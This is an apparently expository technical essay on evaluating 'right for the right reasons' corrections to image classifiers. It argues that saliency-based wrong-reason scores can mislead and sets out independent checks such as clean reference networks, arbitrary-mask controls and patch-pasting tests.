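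The WR score can be misleading, as the results for HINT show. On DecoyMNIST, HINT raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, but Grad-CAM WR also went up, which by itself would suggest that the correction had failed. On DecoyFMNIST, Grad-CAM WR fell from 34.8 to 27.8, which would suggest success, but accuracy did not improve.

Friedrich and colleagues did not expect low scores from HINT, because it rewards the right feature instead of penalising the wrong one. But its explanation term is the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and a mask of the digit:

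$$
L_{\text{exp}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(\mathrm{norm}(\mathrm{GradCAM}(X_n))-M_n\big)^2 .
$$

Here the mask is 0 everywhere outside the digit, so highlighting the square also increases the loss. The coarse Grad-CAM grid may better explain the high score, because rewarding the cells that contain the digit can brighten a cell that also contains part of the square.

On DecoyFMNIST, the corrected networks differ enough in accuracy to test which explanation method ranks them best. If WR measures reliance well, networks with lower scores should have higher accuracy. Across the six corrected networks and the uncorrected one, the rank correlation between low WR and high accuracy is 0.96 with LIME, 0.86 with input gradients and 0.54 with Grad-CAM. None of the six correction methods trained on LIME explanations, whereas RRR-G trained on Grad-CAM and has by far the lowest Grad-CAM score but only the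 fourth-highest accuracy. Seven networks are a small sample. LIME also loses its lead on DecoyMNIST, though the corrected networks' accuracies there are all within 2.5 points of each other.

### Why the method used in training is a poor judge

RRR's score of 0.0 with input gradients is unsurprising, because the penalty pushes the gradients on the square towards zero and WR counts how many of them are still high. The result confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is little evidence of whether the network still uses the square.

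In principle, a network could satisfy the penalty and still rely completely on the square. The squares in the DecoyMNIST training images have only ten shades: 30, 55, 80 and so on up to 255. If the network's response to the shade were flat around each of these values and changed only halfway between neighbouring ones, it could identify every digit from the square alone, even though the gradient on the square would be zero in every training image. The RRR network's WR of 0.0 is compatible with this behaviour, but its test accuracy of 98.8% rules it out.

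Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this weakness with a penalty called R4. R4 penalizes the largest gradient found when the masked pixels vary within a chosen range, rather than only the gradient at the training image. In the staircase example, the search would find a step once it could vary the shade by 12.5 levels. They judged the result by accuracy in the worst-performing group of images rather than by a saliency score. On DecoyMNIST, that accuracy was 22.4% without correction, 85.4% with RRR and 94.7% with the best version of R4.

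Their paper also notes that gradient-based explanations can change even when the predictions do not. The same problem can affect probes, which are simple detectors that read a concept from a network's internal activations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained networks against probes and found that a probe could stop working afterwards, although a refitted probe recovered the concept in most settings.

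A developer can also optimise for a low WR without putting it in the training objective, by choosing the value of λ that gives the lowest score. Suppose nine values of λ all produce networks with a true WR of 35%, and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of the nine scores will be about 29% on average, so correction will look effective when it has changed nothing. Recomputing WR for the chosen λ with new training runs and new images removes this bias.

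CE never trains on a saliency map, so it avoids most of these difficulties, and its scores with all three explanation methods are independent evidence. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistently effective method in Delzer and Bender's comparison of more recent corrections, also works by adding edited images to the training data.

### The missing clean network

With LIME, the RRR network on DecoyMNIST has a WR of 32.1, compared with 59.8 for the uncorrected network. If a network that ignored the squares scored 0, this would mean that about half of the original reliance remains. But the paper, its supplement and the 2023 follow-up don't give a WR for the network trained without squares.

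The share of the excess score that a correction has removed is

$$
\frac{\mathrm{WR}_{\text{original}}-\mathrm{WR}_{\text{corrected}}}{\mathrm{WR}_{\text{original}}-\mathrm{WR}_{\text{clean}}} .
$$

If a clean network scored 0, RRR would have removed 46% of the excess. If it scored 30, RRR would have removed 93%.

The published results suggest that the true figure is closer to 93%. CE restored accuracy to 98.9% without changing the explanations directly, and its network scored 36.9 with LIME, higher than RRR's. In the follow-up, no combination of corrections brought the LIME score on DecoyMNIST below 27.3. LIME may therefore highlight the square in roughly three images in ten whether or not the network uses it. Scoring the clean network that Friedrich and colleagues had already trained would have shown whether this is so.

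*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* includes such a reference. It varies the share of dog pictures that contain the patch, starting at 0%, and reports accuracy and the share of top saliency that falls inside the patch. The saliency share at 0% is the reference level for a network whose training did not reward using the patch.

### Skin photographs: lower scores without better accuracy

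On ISIC 2019, correction lowered WR in 16 of 18 comparisons, but none of the methods improved accuracy on the photographs without patches. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the corrections improved the explanations even though accuracy did not change, and take this as proof that the methods are useful. But the corrections may have changed only the explanations, with the networks relying on the patches as much as before.

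The supplement offers some support for the rival reading. If a correction made a network rely less on patches, the gap in accuracy between the two ISIC test sets should shrink. The gap was 4.6 points without correction and 6.1 points with RRR, a larger increase than variation between runs would normally produce. With RBR it was 14.2 points, although that network's accuracy varied much more. With the other four methods it was between 3.9 and 5.1 points. Friedrich and colleagues themselves write that the higher accuracy on photographs with patches shows that the networks still use the patches to some extent.

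The LIME scores also suggest that little changed in most cases. LIME hides parts of the image, so it is closer to a test of behaviour than the other two methods. RRR halved WR with input gradients but reduced it only from 63.6 to 58.9 with LIME. CDEP reduced the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 5.4 but raised the LIME score. RRR-G was the exception, reducing the scores by at least 45% with all three explanation methods. If any of the six corrections reduced reliance on the patches, it was probably this one, yet its accuracy on photographs without patches did not change.

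The corrections may still have worked even though accuracy did not change. If a patch is enough to make the network answer "benign" but is seldom necessary, as the results of Nauta and colleagues suggest, leaving out the patches would hardly affect accuracy, with or without a correction. The dangerous case is a malignant lesion beside a patch, and the dataset contains no such photographs. Testing the network before and after correction on malignant photographs with patches pasted in would help show whether the corrections worked, but Friedrich and colleagues do not report such a test.

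A correction can also make a network less sensitive to the whole image. Ghitu and colleagues measured how much the input gradients could vary under small changes to the pixels. On ISIC, RRR reduced this variation from 0.42 to 0.0017 in the masked areas. The ratio of masked to unmasked variation only fell from 0.93 to 0.84, so variation in the unmasked areas, which include the lesion, had also fallen by a factor of more than 200. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 51.7% to 63.0%, while average accuracy over the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the network learned poorly from every part of the image.

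### Penalising several explanation methods at once

In their 2023 follow-up, Friedrich and colleagues concluded that WR from the explanation method used in training is not a suitable indicator on its own. Their remedy was to penalise several kinds of explanation together:

$$
L=L_{\text{pred}}+\sum_i \lambda_i L_{\text{exp},i}.
$$

They also added Integrated Gradients to the methods used for scoring. The table gives a selection of their results on DecoyMNIST, in percent.

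| Correction | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 99.1 |
| RRR + RRR-G | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 98.1 |
| RRR + RRR-G + RBR | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 98.3 |
| RBR + HINT | 0.8 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 27.3 | 95.4 |

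Combining RRR and RRR-G gives low scores with both of the explanation methods they penalise and slightly lowers the LIME score. Friedrich and colleagues regard this as better explanation quality. But accuracy was already close to its maximum, so it doesn't indicate whether combining the penalties removed any reliance on the wrong features that remained with either penalty alone.

RRR alone also reduces the score with Integrated Gradients to 0.0, although its penalty uses only plain input gradients. Integrated Gradients averages input gradients, so a network with tiny gradients on the square will usually score low with both methods. An independent check therefore needs a method that works differently, such as LIME.

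The last row shows the risk of choosing a correction by WR. Adding HINT to RBR lowered WR with every explanation method and gave one of the two lowest LIME scores on DecoyMNIST, but it also raised the error rate from 0.9% to 4.6%.

The 2022 paper gives a score of 11.9 for HINT with input gradients, while the follow-up gives 21.9. One figure is probably a misprint, because both papers give the same standard deviation and the same scores for Grad-CAM and LIME. The 21.9 fits better with the follow-up's statement that HINT alone does not improve WR. If 21.9 is correct, HINT barely changed the uncorrected network's score of 23.1.

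### Corrections with arbitrary masks

A correction is supposed to work because the mask marks what the network should ignore. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training with masks that marked the irrelevant rectangle described earlier, and with empty masks, neither of which should help. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the uncorrected network.

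| Method | DecoyMNIST: correct | Arbitrary | Empty | DecoyFMNIST: correct | Arbitrary | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +31.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | −4.2 | +1.8 | +20.3 | +7.9 | +0.5 |
| RBR | +20.2 | −22.1 | +1.5 | +29.3 | −37.3 | +1.4 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.8 | +3.5 | +18.4 | +12.2 | +6.0 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −2.3 |
| CE | +20.0 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +29.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

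CDEP gained 17.8 points on DecoyMNIST with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so almost none of its improvement depended on marking the right place. On DecoyFMNIST, arbitrary masks produced two-thirds of the gain. Friedrich and colleagues presume that CDEP fails this sanity check. The network did become better at classifying images with random squares, but probably because the penalty had a general effect on training. A developer who credited the masks would have no good reason for expecting the same success with other wrong features.

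RBR has the opposite problem. Its accuracy fell by an average of 22.1 points when the masks were arbitrary. The standard deviation was 39.6, which suggests that only some runs dropped to chance accuracy.

The researchers also tried masks that covered only half of the relevant area. For HINT on DecoyFMNIST, these raised accuracy by 21 points, while complete masks didn't improve it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that HINT failed with complete masks because rewarding the right feature is not enough to overcome the wrong one. But HINT improved accuracy with half the information, so unstable training or a badly chosen λ seems more likely.

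*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) had earlier found the same pattern in a different task, answering questions about pictures. Networks trained for this task often guess from the wording of the question, so researchers had trained them to give more weight to the regions that people considered relevant. One such method, HINT, raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% on a test set in which the usual answers to each type of question differ from those in training. Accuracy was almost the same when the relevance scores were inverted (48.0%) or random (48.1%). The results for a second method, self-critical reasoning, varied just as little.

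Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation. They argue that the extra term made the networks fit the training data less closely and rely somewhat less on the question alone to predict answers. With HINT, accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. A penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, and used no information about the picture, reached 48.9% accuracy on the test set. They recommend reporting training accuracy as well as test accuracy, which takes little extra work.

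Friedrich and colleagues report only accuracy for the networks trained with arbitrary masks. Reporting WR would be just as useful. If WR on the square fell as far with arbitrary masks as with correct ones, the drop would not be evidence that the network had learned from the masks.

### Better-placed maps in brain scans

A correction can also improve where the maps point without clearly making them more faithful to the network. Akter and colleagues trained a brain-tumour network to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps and compared it with an ordinarily trained one. The masks here mark the tumour, which is the right feature, so higher scores are better. The share of the maps' mass inside the tumour rose from 11.17% with ordinary training to 18.01% with consistency training, and the pointing game score rose from 27.24% to 36.02%. Classification accuracy rose from 93.63% to 94.87%.

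On these figures alone, the new network seems to rely more on tumours. But the insertion, deletion and IROF results reported earlier conflict on which network has the more faithful maps. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation should not count as better faithfulness. They recommend reporting the two separately, along with a direct measure of whatever property the training targeted. In their own experiment that property was the consistency of the maps, which they did not measure.

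The training never used the tumour masks, which makes the better localisation more interesting than a low WR after RRR. But the training did act on Grad-CAM maps, and the researchers also computed every score from Grad-CAM maps. Testing with a second explanation method would show whether the improvement extends beyond Grad-CAM. The study used only one dataset, one type of network and one random seed. The dataset also has a known flaw, because earlier work had predicted the tumour type from parts of the scans outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, although only 3.2% of the Grad-CAM mass fell inside the tumour before the correction and 5.1% after it.

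Hagos and colleagues trust the maps more. When they penalised their clothing classifier for highlighting the squares, its maps matched the clothing much better, but accuracy fell from 87.65% to 85.53%. They consider the better explanations worth the small loss. That is reasonable only if the new maps reflect a change in what the network uses, which they did not test. The lower accuracy does not show whether this changed. On their other dataset, where the position of the square depends on the class, they attribute the higher accuracy of some networks to that regularity. This suggests that the squares helped on the test images as well, so a network could lose accuracy because it had stopped using them.

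### When to accept a correction

A corrected network should be tested on images that were not used to train it or to choose λ. It is best to decide beforehand what results would be good enough. The following invented figures for a skin-lesion classifier show why several checks are necessary. The developer has penalised input gradients on the patches and kept LIME for testing. "Switched" is the share of malignant answers that become benign when someone pastes in a patch, and sensitivity is the share of cancers that the network identifies in photographs without patches.

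| Network | WR, input gradients | WR, LIME | Switched | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Clean reference | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Corrected, A | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Corrected, B | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Corrected, C | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

A has the best score of all the networks on the measure that training optimised. But its LIME score has hardly changed, and a patch still reverses four in five malignant answers, so only its gradients have changed. The patches don't affect B's answers, but B misses almost half of the cancers. C comes close to the clean reference on both LIME and switched answers without losing sensitivity. C and the clean reference differ by 2 percentage points in switched answers, but with 200 images per network the margin of error is about 5 points, so this test can't distinguish them.

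The held-out explanation method must work on the task in question. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests explanation methods on classifiers that rely increasingly on a planted shortcut, checking whether attribution to the real concepts falls along with accuracy on clean images. The paper's proposed method passed on both datasets. For two others, attribution correlated positively with accuracy on celebrity photographs (0.71 and 0.66) but negatively on everyday scenes, where they attributed more to the real concepts as the classifier used them less. LIME's score for C is therefore useful only if LIME can distinguish the original network from the clean reference. If the correction penalised explanations from every suitable method, none is left for an independent check, and the decision has to rest on the tests that change the input.

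The clean reference should come from images in which patches are equally common in both classes. This reference also helps the developer avoid aiming for too low a score. A WR of 0.00 with input gradients is well below the clean network's 0.20, and forcing the score down that far may damage the network, as it did when Friedrich and colleagues combined RBR with HINT. Training a second corrected network with arbitrary masks would show how much of the improvement comes from marking the patches.

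Network C may still have replaced the patches with something else. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, demonstrated this kind of substitution with small coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules: the four corner pixels matched, or the three pixels at the top centre all differed. When the researchers penalised the use of the corners, the network's explanations moved to the top centre, and vice versa. A penalty on one predictive feature doesn't stop the network from using any other, and nothing in the training objective makes it use the lesion rather than a ruler.

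To look for a substitute feature, the developer should first draw a new random sample of maps from the corrected network, since maps from the original may not show a feature that it hardly used. The developer should also repeat the pasting test for every other suspected feature, before and after correction. Suppose pasting a ruler into malignant photographs switched 8% of the original network's answers but switches 41% of C's. C has then replaced one wrong feature with another and should not pass, even though its results for patches are excellent. The developer can retrain with both rulers and patches masked, then run all the tests again, including the one for patches.
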